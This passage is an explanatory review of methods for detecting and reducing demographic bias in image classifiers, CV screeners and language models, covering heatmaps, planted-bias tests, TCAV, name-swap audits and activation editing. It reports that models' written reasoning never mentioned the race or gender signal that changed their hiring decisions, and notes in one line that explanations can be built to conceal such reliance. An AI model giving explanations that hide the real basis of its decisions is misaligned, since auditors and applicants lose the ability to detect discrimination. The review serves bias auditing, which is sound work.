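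Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, are harder to classify because the correct label depends on who is writing. In *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), Llama-Guard-3 flagged texts containing the n-word at some of its highest rates, even when the use was reclaimed. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) found that Perspective API gave all of the paper's examples containing the n-word an "identity attack" score of at least 0.40, as if the writer were always someone outside the Black community. Jigsaw is retiring Perspective API rather than correcting it, and the API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* lists 31 December 2026 as its last day.

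Dialect bias also affects language model training. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reviews evidence that automated filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English from training text. It also cites a study that found that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, were about 4% less accurate on average on texts in that dialect.

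## Image heatmaps, and tests on models with a known bias

A heatmap is a coloured overlay on a photograph that shows which regions raised a classifier's score for a label. Integrated gradients does roughly the same for the words of a comment. Making a heatmap requires no edited photographs or labels for race or sex, so it is a natural first check on an image classifier. In one well-known case, researchers used heatmaps to find a gender shortcut, which they then reduced. Other teams have tested how far such findings can be trusted by deliberately building biases into classifiers and checking whether heatmaps and other methods detect them.

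### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a heatmap method of the same name for convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across a picture. Each detector produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where its pattern occurs. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a standard image network, the grid is 14 × 14 cells. Detectors at that depth can respond to whole parts of objects, and the grid still records where those parts are.

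The method starts from one label, whose score before conversion to a probability is y. For each feature map A^k, a program computes how fast y rises when each cell of the map rises slightly, and averages this over all Z cells:

α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_i Σ_j ∂y/∂A^k_ij.

The average, α_k, is the weight of that feature map for that label. The program then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

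heatmap = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k).

Finally, it stretches the grid to the size of the photograph.

Suppose a network has two feature maps, one for long hair and one for stethoscopes, and the photograph shows a long-haired doctor. The hair map has a 4 at the head, the stethoscope map has a 3 at the chest, and all other cells are 0. If the weights for "nurse" are 0.5 for the hair map and −0.2 for the stethoscope map, the total is 2 at the head and −0.6 at the chest. The heatmap for "nurse" therefore highlights only the head and does not show that the stethoscope lowered the score. If the weights for "doctor" are −0.5 and 0.2, the heatmap for "doctor" highlights only the chest.

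Selvaraju and colleagues compared their Grad-CAM heatmaps with a more direct test, in which they covered patches of 2,510 photographs and recorded how the model's score changed. The rank correlation between the two was 0.254, which is weak but higher than the 0.168 to 0.220 for three older methods.

### Doctors and nurses

For their best-known demonstration, the team trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each profession from a popular image search engine. The network did well on other images from the same search but was only 82% accurate on the test set.

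The heatmaps suggested why, because they highlighted people's faces and hairstyles. The network was also labelling several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The team then counted the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. A rule that called every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would have labelled about 85.5% of those images correctly.

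They added images of female doctors and male nurses, kept the total for each label the same, and retrained. Accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set, and in the examples they published, the heatmaps had moved to white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves. In one of these examples both networks gave the right answer, but the first network's heatmap was on the face, a difference that could not have been detected from accuracy alone.

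A highlighted face does not by itself prove that the model relies on gender, since a face also shows other traits, such as age. The case is convincing because the errors, the image counts and the effect of rebalancing also suggest that the model relied on gender. It would be stronger if the paper gave separate accuracies for men and women.

### Guessing gender from the scene

A captioning model writes a sentence about a picture one word at a time, and when it chooses between "man" and "woman" it is in effect classifying gender. In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) suspected that such models often based this choice on the surroundings, such as a kitchen or a snowboard. Their photographs came from MSCOCO, a large captioned collection with about three times as many pictures of men as of women. Some of the gender labels were guesses, because the people who wrote the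 captions sometimes put "man" for a snowboarder whose gender was not visible.

An ordinary model used the wrong gender word for 34.1% of the women and 4.2% of the men. The team first tried two simple remedies, which were to show the model equal numbers of men and women, and to multiply the loss on gender words by ten. Their own method, Equalizer, adds two penalties to the training loss. One applies to copies of the photographs with the person blanked out, where nothing should favour either word:

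|p("woman") − p("man")|.

The other applies to the full photographs. For a picture of a woman it is

p("man") / (p("woman") + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and for a picture of a man the two words change places. This penalty is small whenever the right word is much more likely than the wrong one, so the model remains free to write "person" when it is unsure.

| Training | Women: right word | Women: wrong word | Women: neutral word | Men: right word | Men: wrong word | Men: neutral word |
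|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.3% | 34.1% | 19.6% | 75.1% | 4.2% | 20.7% |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 47.7% | 33.8% | 18.5% | 75.9% | 4.4% | 19.7% |
| Gender words count tenfold | 60.6% | 29.8% | 9.6% | 87.8% | 7.0% | 5.2% |
| Equalizer | 57.4% | 13.0% | 29.6% | 59.0% | 4.6% | 36.4% |

Equal numbers of women and men barely helped, probably because women still appeared more often with some objects and men with others. Equalizer cut the errors on women by more than half. One drawback was that its captions for men were vaguer and used the word "man" less often than before.

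To check whether the model now relied on the person, Burns and colleagues made a Grad-CAM heatmap for each gender word and recorded whether its highest point fell inside the person's outline. For pictures of men, this happened 34.3% of the time with the ordinary model and 45.2% with Equalizer, compared with 19.5% for a random point. Heatmaps made by covering one square of the picture at a time gave 40.4% and 51.1%.

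Even after the correction, the heatmap's highest point missed the man in about half the pictures. The heatmaps may be too coarse to locate a small figure, since the Grad-CAM grid had only 8 × 8 cells, or the model may still have been relying on the scene. When the team blanked out the person, Equalizer still wrote "man" about twice as often as "woman", which gives some support to the second explanation. However, part of that difference may reflect the larger number of men in the training data.

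### Planted tags and false alarms

Nobody knew in advance how much these two networks relied on gender, so neither case can show how often heatmaps miss a bias or indicate one that isn't there. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested heatmap methods by replacing the trained weights of image networks with random numbers. This destroys what a network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change completely. Maps from some methods, including guided backpropagation, hardly changed and looked much like the output of a program that traces edges. Grad-CAM passed this test, but passing only shows that a heatmap depends on the network in some way.

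Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, for example, they stamped a hospital tag on every image of a child who had not reached puberty. In other versions they used a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

To confirm whether each network relied on a signal, they added the signal to images that lacked it and that the network had put in a class other than the one associated with the signal. They then counted how many images switched to the associated class. They classified a network as biased if more than 85% switched, and as clean if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class.

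They then tested four attribution methods, not including Grad-CAM, by comparing each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. Unrelated natural images score below 0.005 on the similarity measure, and they treat anything above 0.75 as high. A useful method's maps should score high for the biased network and low for the clean one.

| Method | Hand X-rays, biased network | Hand X-rays, clean network | Dogs, biased network | Dogs, clean network |
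|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the network did not. On the dog images, the plain gradient matched the ideal map better for the clean network than for the biased one. Guided backpropagation found the tag most reliably but also produced the most convincing false positives, as one might expect of a method that mostly traces edges. None of the four methods reliably showed the network's reliance on the blurred background.

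Someone who does not suspect a tag may also inspect only images without one. On hand X-rays without the tag, the maps of the biased and clean networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps gave no sign of the tag. The lower scores mean the two networks' maps differed, but an auditor rarely has a clean network for comparison, and a map cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

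The team also tested explanations on 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For biased networks, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with either SmoothGrad maps or a list of the training images that had most influenced each of the network's answers. Explanations made people a little more cautious but did not lead them to reject the biased networks. Warning participants about possible shortcuts did not change any of the three medians.

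*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanation methods when the shortcut is unknown, and is more hopeful, arguing that some of them may be effective. The disagreement is partly about what counts as detection, because a measurable difference between two networks' maps may mean nothing to a person who sees only one of them.

### Finding a bias and measuring it

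In *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, Tong and Kagal (2020) tested whether heatmaps can be used to measure how large a gender bias is, again using doctors and nurses. They trained five networks that differed only in the share of men among the doctors in the training data, with the share reversed for the nurses. They then examined 200 Grad-CAM heatmaps per network and counted those that highlighted the face, head, hair or gender-specific headwear.

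The accuracy gap in the table is the difference in accuracy between men and women, averaged over the two occupations. (The paper gives 2.0 points for the balanced network, but the accuracies it reports work out at 4.0.)

| Men among training doctors | Accuracy gap | Heatmaps on face, head or hair |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.4 points | 19% |
| 75% | 3.7 points | 20% |
| 50% | 4.0 points | 16% |
| 25% | 9.2 points | 18% |
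| 0% | 25.9 points | 19% |

The accuracy gap varied sevenfold across the networks, while the share of suspicious heatmaps stayed between 16% and 20%. An auditor who saw a share of 19% could not have told the most biased network from a nearly fair one without a balanced network for comparison. Examining errors among the suspicious heatmaps separately for men and women gave a better estimate. However, this requires gender labels, and anyone who has those can compute the accuracy gap directly.

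Tong and Kagal also trained a network to tell basketball players from volleyball players. The training photographs linked basketball equally to men and to red jerseys. Most heatmaps highlighted the jersey and shorts. The jersey did cause the larger gap in accuracy, but it made the effect of gender hard to estimate.

A stricter test, using images of ships, found the same weakness in heatmaps. In *HullProbe*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) trained networks to sort ships into two groups by their superstructure, the part above the deck, and tinted the hulls red or blue so that the colour matched the label in 90% of the training images. They trained one network normally and four with corrections that other researchers had tested on blond hair. For each network, they measured how often recolouring the hull flipped a correct answer and what share of the heatmap's weight fell on the hull. RISE, one of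 their three heatmap methods, covers random parts of the picture many times and averages the effects.

| Training | Worst-group accuracy | Flips when the hull changes colour | Grad-CAM weight on the hull | Integrated gradients | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3% | 38.9% | 34% | 21% | 12% |
| Subsampling | 42.0% | 33.5% | 32% | 18% | 12% |
| Just Train Twice | 41.0% | 34.3% | 36% | 23% | 12% |
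| Group DRO | 60.0% | 19.6% | 33% | 18% | 12% |
| Last-layer retraining | 73.0% | 12.0% | 31% | 20% | 12% |

The hull filled about 12% of the picture. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients gave it a larger share of their weight than that, while RISE did not. But the weights hardly changed as the reliance fell. Group DRO cut the flip rate from 38.9% to 19.6%, while the Grad-CAM weight on the hull went only from 34% to 33%. Across the five networks, the flip rate varied by 27 percentage points, and no heatmap's weight on the hull varied by more than 5.

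The comparison may be slightly unfair to the heatmaps. Recolouring tests the tint alone, but a network that ignores the tint can still use the shape of the hull, and the heatmap would then highlight the hull anyway. This is also a limitation in practice, because a heatmap over a face cannot separate skin tone from bone structure.

Worst-group accuracy did much better than the heatmaps. Its correlation with the flip rate was −0.97 across three kinds of planted colour cue, which supports using it on CelebA to measure reliance.

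Direct edits can also mislead. In a second experiment, Mohammad and Younis replaced parts of one ship with parts of another and found that about two thirds of the apparent effect remained when both ships were the same type. That portion came from visible seams and ordinary variation between ships, so they subtracted it. Tests that edit faces need a similar control, such as the regenerated portraits in *Beyond Skin Tone*.

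### A theorem about attribution

Better software may not solve the problem, because attribution scores can leave out the information an auditor wants. Suppose a classifier's score f(x) depends only on the brightness x of a face, from 0 to 1, and an auditor uses integrated gradients to explain the score at x = 1, with x = 0 as the baseline. The credits must add up to the change in score, a property called completeness, so brightness gets a credit of f(1) − f(0) regardless of how the score varies between those two points.

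One classifier's score might be 0.6x, while another's might rise to 0.9 at x = 0.75 and then fall in a straight line to 0.6 at x = 1. Brightness gets a credit of 0.6 in both, but darkening the face from 1 to 0.9 lowers the first score from 0.60 to 0.54 and raises the second from 0.60 to 0.72. Nobody could predict these opposite effects from the credits, which are the same.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) for attribution methods that are both complete and linear, as integrated gradients and SHAP are. Linear roughly means that when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, the credits add up in the same way. The theorem also assumes that the possible models include functions that can bend freely near the input, as neural networks can.

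Suppose an auditor uses such credits to decide whether a small increase in a feature would raise the score. In the worst case over the possible models,

true positive rate + true negative rate ≤ 1.

A coin toss also gets a total of 1, so the credits are not guaranteed to do better than guessing. The same paper extends the result to finding spurious features.

The theorem describes the worst case, and the credits may be much more informative for a particular trained network. In a linear model, for instance, they show which way a feature moves the score. The theorem also doesn't cover Grad-CAM, whose values need not sum to a particular total, though the experiments with planted biases give separate reasons for caution there. It doesn't limit direct tests either. An auditor can find out what a small change would do by making it and running the model again, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

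A developer can also deliberately build a model whose explanations show no reliance on race or sex even though its decisions depend on them.

### Testing for a named concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. TCAV measures how much a network relies on a concept instead of a region of the image. An auditor who suspects that a network relies on gender runs pictures of women and pictures of men through it, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by the numbers they produce in one of the network's layers. The vector v, at right angles to the classifier's boundary, points from "men" towards "women" in that layer.

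For each picture x of, say, a nurse, the program measures whether a small step in that direction would raise the nurse score:

S(x) = ∇y(x) · v,

where ∇y(x) is the gradient of the score with respect to the numbers in that layer. The TCAV score is the share of nurse pictures for which S(x) is positive. The linear classifier is only a probe, while the second step tests whether the score responds to gender.

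Adebayo and colleagues found that TCAV detected the planted tag and stripes when they tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the attribution maps, but missed the planted blurred background. TCAV was also the only method that led participants to reject a biased dog classifier (their median answer was 2), and it did so only when the researchers had told them what shortcuts to expect. If nobody tested the planted signal as a concept, the scores for other concepts did not reveal it.

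TCAV was little better than heatmaps at measuring how biased a network was. Tong and Kagal ran it on their five networks and averaged the difference between the scores for "men" and "women". The difference was 6.5 points for the balanced network and between 32.5 and 44.0 for the others, so TCAV separated balanced from unbalanced training. But the difference was 37.5 for the network trained with 75% male doctors, whose accuracy gap was under 4 points, and 34.5 for the one trained with no male doctors, whose accuracy gap was almost 26. One likely reason is that TCAV counts how many pictures respond to the concept and ignores how strongly they respond.

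Some individual scores are also puzzling. In the network whose training pictures of nurses were all of women, a step towards "men" raised the nurse score for 98% of pictures, and a step towards "women" raised it for 56%. The training data would suggest the reverse, though two columns in the paper may have been swapped.

The concept pictures can introduce their own bias. Tong and Kagal used 100 pictures for each gender and noticed that most showed white people. Their "gender" direction therefore partly measured race, which inflated some of the scores for volleyball players. Portraits from a standard face collection worked badly because the classifier's photographs showed more of the body. Collecting suitable pictures took about as much work as building a labelled test set.

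### Comparing three networks

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) still uses heatmaps, but its method, OSCAR, compares them across three networks: the network under audit, a reference network trained for the same task on data balanced by sex, and a network trained to predict sex. OSCAR divides the test pictures into blocks. For each network, it ranks the blocks in each picture by their average heatmap weight, then produces an overall ranking from each block's median rank across all the pictures.

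A regression then removes from the other two rankings whatever the reference network's ranking can predict. OSCAR's main measure is the correlation between what is left:

ρ = corr(e_audited, e_sex).

The correlation rises if the jaw matters more than the reference suggests, both to the audited network and to the network that predicts sex. A high correlation suggests that the audited network has picked up cues to sex that a balanced network would not need. Each block's contribution to the correlation can also be drawn as a map.

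Achara and colleagues introduced the bias by choosing which images to train on. Of 10,000 CelebA photographs, only 25 showed blond men and only 25 showed non-blond women. They used the same method for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and a similar one for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The correlation was 0.85 to 0.97 for hair colour, 0.76 to 0.92 for the X-rays, and 0.89 for the brain scans.

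Unlike the heatmap weights on the ships, this measure fell as the bias shrank. When the team raised the share of exceptions in the training data from 0.5% to 40%, the correlation dropped to around zero for the X-rays and below zero for hair colour, and the maps for hair colour moved from the lower face towards the hair. Although one network relied on sex less when trained on balanced data, a probe could still predict sex from its features almost as well, with an AUC of 0.972 compared with 0.982 for the most biased training data.

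The team also used the maps to try to repair the networks without retraining, by turning down the blocks associated with sex and turning up those associated with the task. On hair colour, this raised worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8% in one type of network and from 17.2% to 38.0% in another. Maps with their blocks shuffled gave no consistent benefit. On chest X-rays, accuracy for the worst group rose only from 25.9% to 30.3% in one network and fell slightly in the other.

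OSCAR needs aligned images, so that the same block covers the same part of the face or chest in each one, and it depends on the quality of the underlying heatmaps. Its evidence is correlational, because the method does not involve editing a feature such as the jaw to see whether the model's answer changes. It also has no obvious threshold, since the negative values for hair colour show that the measure does not simply fall to zero as bias weakens.

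Auditors also need labels for sex and enough data to train a balanced network. With those they could measure worst-group accuracy, so OSCAR mainly adds the location of the cues. That could be valuable for medical images, where networks can detect race from signals that doctors cannot see and heatmaps have failed to locate.

### An agent that tests its own guesses

TCAV and OSCAR both test for reliance on a feature that researchers already suspect. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, tried to automate the choice of features to test as well. Their agent, SAIA, is a language model that can run the classifier on any picture, find the pictures that score highest, and generate or edit new ones. It proposes features that might affect the score and designs experiments to test them.

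When the agent reaches a conclusion, for example that a detector responds to teddy bears mainly in classrooms, a second language model describes one set of pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right and another set that should score low. An image generator draws the pictures, and the detector scores them. If the scores of the two sets do not differ enough, the agent revises its conclusion and starts another round. It can run up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four.

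To test the agent, Li and colleagues built 130 object detectors with 18 kinds of known bias. Each combines an ordinary detector with a second program that checks for some attribute and lowers the detector's score if that attribute is missing. One apron detector gives its full score only when a woman is wearing the apron.

The agent's descriptions predicted the detectors' behaviour better with each round. They also predicted it better than the descriptions of an older agent that had the same tools but no self-check. When the bias was strong, a language model comparing descriptions with the true bias picked SAIA's about 60% of the time, modestly above the 50% expected by chance.

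Biases that involved two attributes were harder to find. The team built five detectors that required both attributes together, such as a bench that was both wooden and on a beach, and SAIA found both in 80% of cases. For five more detectors that needed only one of the two, it found both in 20%, probably because it stopped after finding one explanation that worked. The older agent never found both attributes in either test. An agent that stops early could find a classifier's gender bias and miss its racial bias.

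SAIA also did worse when the planted bias contradicted a stereotype, as with an apron detector that responded more strongly to aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's learned associations limit the hypotheses it generates. Image generators are another source of error because they are less reliable for unusual subjects.

The planted detectors are also simpler than a real network, since a separate program applies each bias according to a fixed rule. The agent did report plausible dependencies in real models. It found that CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, recognises teachers partly by the classroom behind them, and that a detector for self-driving cars responds more strongly to pedestrians on crossings. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one built on today's much stronger models would probably score higher.

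## Occupation and CV classifiers: removing and swapping names

A photograph shows a person's apparent sex, but an employer can delete the name from a CV before a program reads it. Deleting names does not guarantee that a hiring tool is unbiased, though it is the obvious remedy. Swapping one name for another, which has become the standard way to test for bias, is also less conclusive than it looks.

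### Amazon's CV-scoring tool

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, Reuters, 2018) reports that an Amazon team had been building programs since 2014 to review CVs and score applicants from one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised the system was not gender-neutral for software developer and other technical jobs. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* adds that the program marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and preferred "masculine" language. Amazon edited the program to treat such terms as neutral. By early 2017 the company had abandoned the tool because it could not guarantee that the program would not learn other ways to discriminate.

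Reuters based its account on five unnamed people, who described an internal experiment that outsiders could not test. The account offers a plausible shortcut but does not measure how strongly the program relied on it. Besides the bias, the technology was returning results almost at random, according to Arab News's version of the story (2018).

### Predicting occupations from biographies

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, studied the same problem with public data. They collected 397,340 online biographies in English from 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. Each biography begins with a sentence that states the person's occupation, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The researchers removed that sentence and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns.

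An occupation classifier can affect whom recruiters find when they search the web for people who hold a particular job, although it does not decide whom they hire. If it classifies a surgeon as a professor, that surgeon will not appear in a search for surgeons.

The team compared three kinds of model. The simplest, a bag of words, records only which words occur in the text. Another averages the words' embeddings. The third is a recurrent neural network, which reads the words in order and learns how much weight, called attention, to give each one. They trained each model once on the full text and once after deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms". For each occupation y they then computed

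Gap_y = P(Ŷ = y | woman, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y | man, Y = y),

which is the difference in true positive rates. A negative gap means that the classifier misses a larger share of the women in that occupation than of the men.

The classifiers tended to miss whichever gender was rare in an occupation, so the gap closely followed the share of women. The table gives this correlation, and its last column shows how many answers changed when the researchers removed first names and swapped the other gendered words, such as "she" for "he".

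| Model | Correlation, full text | Correlation, gendered words deleted | Answers changed by the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Averaged embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

All three models therefore relied on explicit signs of gender, although some of the changes may come from losing the first name rather than from the swap. The errors often followed stereotypes. The bag-of-words model recognised some female rappers only after the swap, and it had originally given 14.7% of them the occupation "model".

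### How a gap enlarges an imbalance

Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. With the full text, the bag-of-words model recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Out of 1,000 surgeons, 146 would be women and 854 men, and the model would find about 80 of the women and 606 of the men. Women would then be only 11.6% of the surgeons it found. In general,

odds of a woman among those found = odds of a woman in the occupation × (true positive rate for women / true positive rate for men).

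The last factor is 0.77 for surgeons. If another program with the same error rates searched only among the surgeons already found, the share of women would fall to 9.2%, and after five rounds in total it would be 4.4%. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran a similar simulation for ten rounds, using the recurrent network's gaps and letting the gap widen as the minority shrank. The imbalances grew.

These calculations assume that each round's mistakes are unrelated to those of the round before. But a program normally gives the same answer when it reads the same biography again, so it would miss nobody new in the second round. The calculations also assume that no new people enter the occupation. The first step, from 14.6% to 11.6%, depends on neither assumption.

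### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting names and gendered words narrowed the gaps and left overall accuracy roughly the same, but a large gap remained for some occupations.

To test whether the edited text still encoded gender, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict gender from it. They used equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations, so knowing the occupation could not help. The bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the recurrent network 68.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The words that got the most attention were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female".

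The occupation network trained on edited text also gave more attention to "women" than the network trained on full text did. Without "she", it apparently relied on the next best clue, much as the hair-colour network relied on hair length when it could no longer use the face. It even gave a lot of attention to "she" when the researchers put the word back, although the word never appeared in its training text. "She" has an embedding similar to those of other words about women, so what the network had learned about those words also applied to "she".

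High attention to a word does not prove that the classifier relies on it, and the team did not delete "women" to see which predictions changed. Proxies may not explain all of the remaining gap either. Men and women may specialise in different branches of an occupation, and a classifier will recognise the more common branches more easily.

Removing more words from the text would not solve the problem, because many words are slightly correlated with gender. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German CVs written by language models and found that a few neutral-looking word choices still revealed gender after anonymisation, although ethnicity was only weakly recoverable.

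A program that can infer someone's background may not use it. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 CVs for professional jobs in Sydney that differed only in a passage about community work and interests. Nine open language models identified the intended ethnic background 75.7% of the time. They always did when the passage was explicit, but with the faintest hints the rate ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%, depending on the model. Yet when the models scored the CVs for a job, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100. Their yes-or-no decisions were less informative because most of the models shortlisted everyone.

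### The name-swap test

A language model can screen CVs without being trained for the task. A user puts a job advert and a CV in the prompt and asks whether to interview the candidate. An auditor then has no set of past hiring decisions to inspect for imbalances, so researchers have borrowed an experiment that economists designed for human employers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) describe a 2004 study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with names typical of White Americans received 50% more callbacks than CVs with names typical of Black Americans.

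Gao and colleagues ran the experiment on 14 language models, using 6,006 real US job adverts. For each advert they made four pairs of candidates with the same education, work history, age and gender but different names, giving 24,024 pairs. The gap in acceptance rates is

Δ = P(yes | White name) − P(yes | Black name) = (b − c) / n,

where n is the number of pairs, b counts the pairs in which only the candidate with the White name got a "yes", and c counts those in which only the candidate with the Black name did. Pairs with two identical answers cancel out. For GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, so the gap was 510 / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

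To measure the uncertainty, the researchers drew 6,006 adverts at random from their collection, allowing repeats, and recomputed the gap. They drew whole adverts because the four pairs for one advert are not independent. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results lay between 1.82 and 2.43 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The gap looks small because the model accepted 91% of all candidates, but it is more noticeable in the rejection rates, which were roughly 10% for candidates with Black names and 8% for those with White names.

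For GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, b was 871 and c was 904. The gap was −0.14 points, with an interval from −0.48 to +0.21, so the test showed no clear preference. But the two candidates got different answers in 7.4% of pairs, compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. These differences went in both directions about equally, and some may be noise of the kind that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured by re-running unchanged patient descriptions.

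### Rankings that depended on how common a name was

An earlier audit, Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), tested rankings rather than yes-or-no answers. It used three embedding models, which turn a document into a list of numbers. Wilson and Caliskan added names to more than 500 real CVs, measured how similar each CV was to a job description, and selected the 10% that were most similar. They then tested whether one group was selected significantly more often, for each model and each of nine occupations.

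White names were ahead in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Male names were ahead in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%. Black male names did worst, and White male names were ahead of them in every test. These percentages show how often a significant difference occurred but don't measure its size.

The race result depended on the choice of names. The White names were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names, to match the proportions of the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan used White names that were as rare as the Black ones, the result reversed, with Black names ahead in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The original comparison is closer to what real applicants would experience, since distinctively Black names are rarer, but the matched comparison is better evidence about the cause. It suggests that the models responded largely to how familiar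 a name was.

### Realistic job contexts

Karvonen and Marks (2025) suspected that earlier name-swap tests were too simple. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, the models they tested showed little or no bias when given a bare prompt and an instruction not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks then kept the instruction and added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the racial gap in interview rates rose from about 2 percentage points to 11 for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, and was between 6 and 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

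Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, with differences of up to 12 points. Removing the language about diversity on Meta's careers page, the obvious possible cause, left the gaps about the same size.

Asking the model to write out its reasoning before deciding eliminated the measurable bias in the Meta test, but the bias returned when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender in the explanations. The researchers also looked closely at 63 CVs on which changing the demographic signal had changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. The model's reasoning never acknowledged that signal.

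Anonymising the CVs did not eliminate racial bias either. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added a line about membership of a college alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

### Editing the model's internal directions

Since neither instructions nor anonymisation worked reliably, Karvonen and Marks changed the numbers inside the model. Their method is a gentler relative of concept erasure, which tries to remove an attribute from a network's representation. They ran a separate set of invented decision scenarios through each model and averaged its internal activations for each group. The difference between the averages for White and Black people, after rescaling, gives a direction u that stands for race, and they found a direction for gender in the same way.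 Whenever the model processes new text, a program replaces each activation vector v with

v′ = v − (v·u_race − b_race) u_race − (v·u_gender − b_gender) u_gender.

v·u is the position of vector v along direction u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If White candidates average 3 on the race direction and Black candidates average 1, the midpoint is 2. A CV at 3.4 and another at 0.8 both move to 2, so later layers cannot use that number to distinguish them. The program repeats this for every word in every layer.

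On four open models, the edit usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. It also reduced the bias from college affiliations, even though the directions came from different texts. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.10 to 1.11 points for three of the models and by 3.71 for the smallest, Gemma-3 12B. Where there had been no bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. The method requires access to the model's internals, so employers who are customers of closed models cannot use it.

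### Removing a stereotype but keeping recognition

A model that could not tell that a name is usually a woman's would be worse at tasks such as translation. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, therefore asked whether a model can lose a stereotype and still recognise demographic groups. They had Gemma-2-9B label names by race or gender to test recognition. To test stereotyping, they had it label occupations in the same way, since an occupation has no race or gender.

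They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. With integrated gradients, the attribution method described earlier for words, they found the 100 features in each layer that contributed most to a task, and set them to zero. They measured stereotyping by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL = Σ_c P(c) · log(P(c) / R(c)),

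where P(c) is the share of answers giving label c and R(c) is an equal share for every label. The divergence is zero if the model gives all the labels equally often.

Removing features that contributed to race labels for names lowered racial stereotyping by 34.2% and accuracy on names by 2.1%. The equivalent edit for gender lowered stereotyping by 6.1% and raised accuracy by 0.8%. Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotyping and recognition use independent mechanisms.

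The gender result only weakly supports that. If a model labels nurses "female" 90% of the time, lowering the divergence by 6.1% would bring that to about 89%. For race, a label given 90% of the time, with the rest split evenly among the other three, would fall to about 78%. These edits leave most of the stereotype in place. Oddly, removing the features that contributed most to labelling names also barely affected the labelling. The model may store the same information in several places, so some of the stereotype could survive there too.

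Other edits did harm. One method of choosing features to edit increased racial stereotyping by more than 95%, and another reduced accuracy on names by 14.5%. Removing features by attribution also made the model's predictions of the education jobs require 75.5% worse, because it began to predict "bachelor's degree" for almost every job. These tests did not involve hiring decisions, so they do not show how such edits would affect a CV screener.

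### Opposite results in 2026

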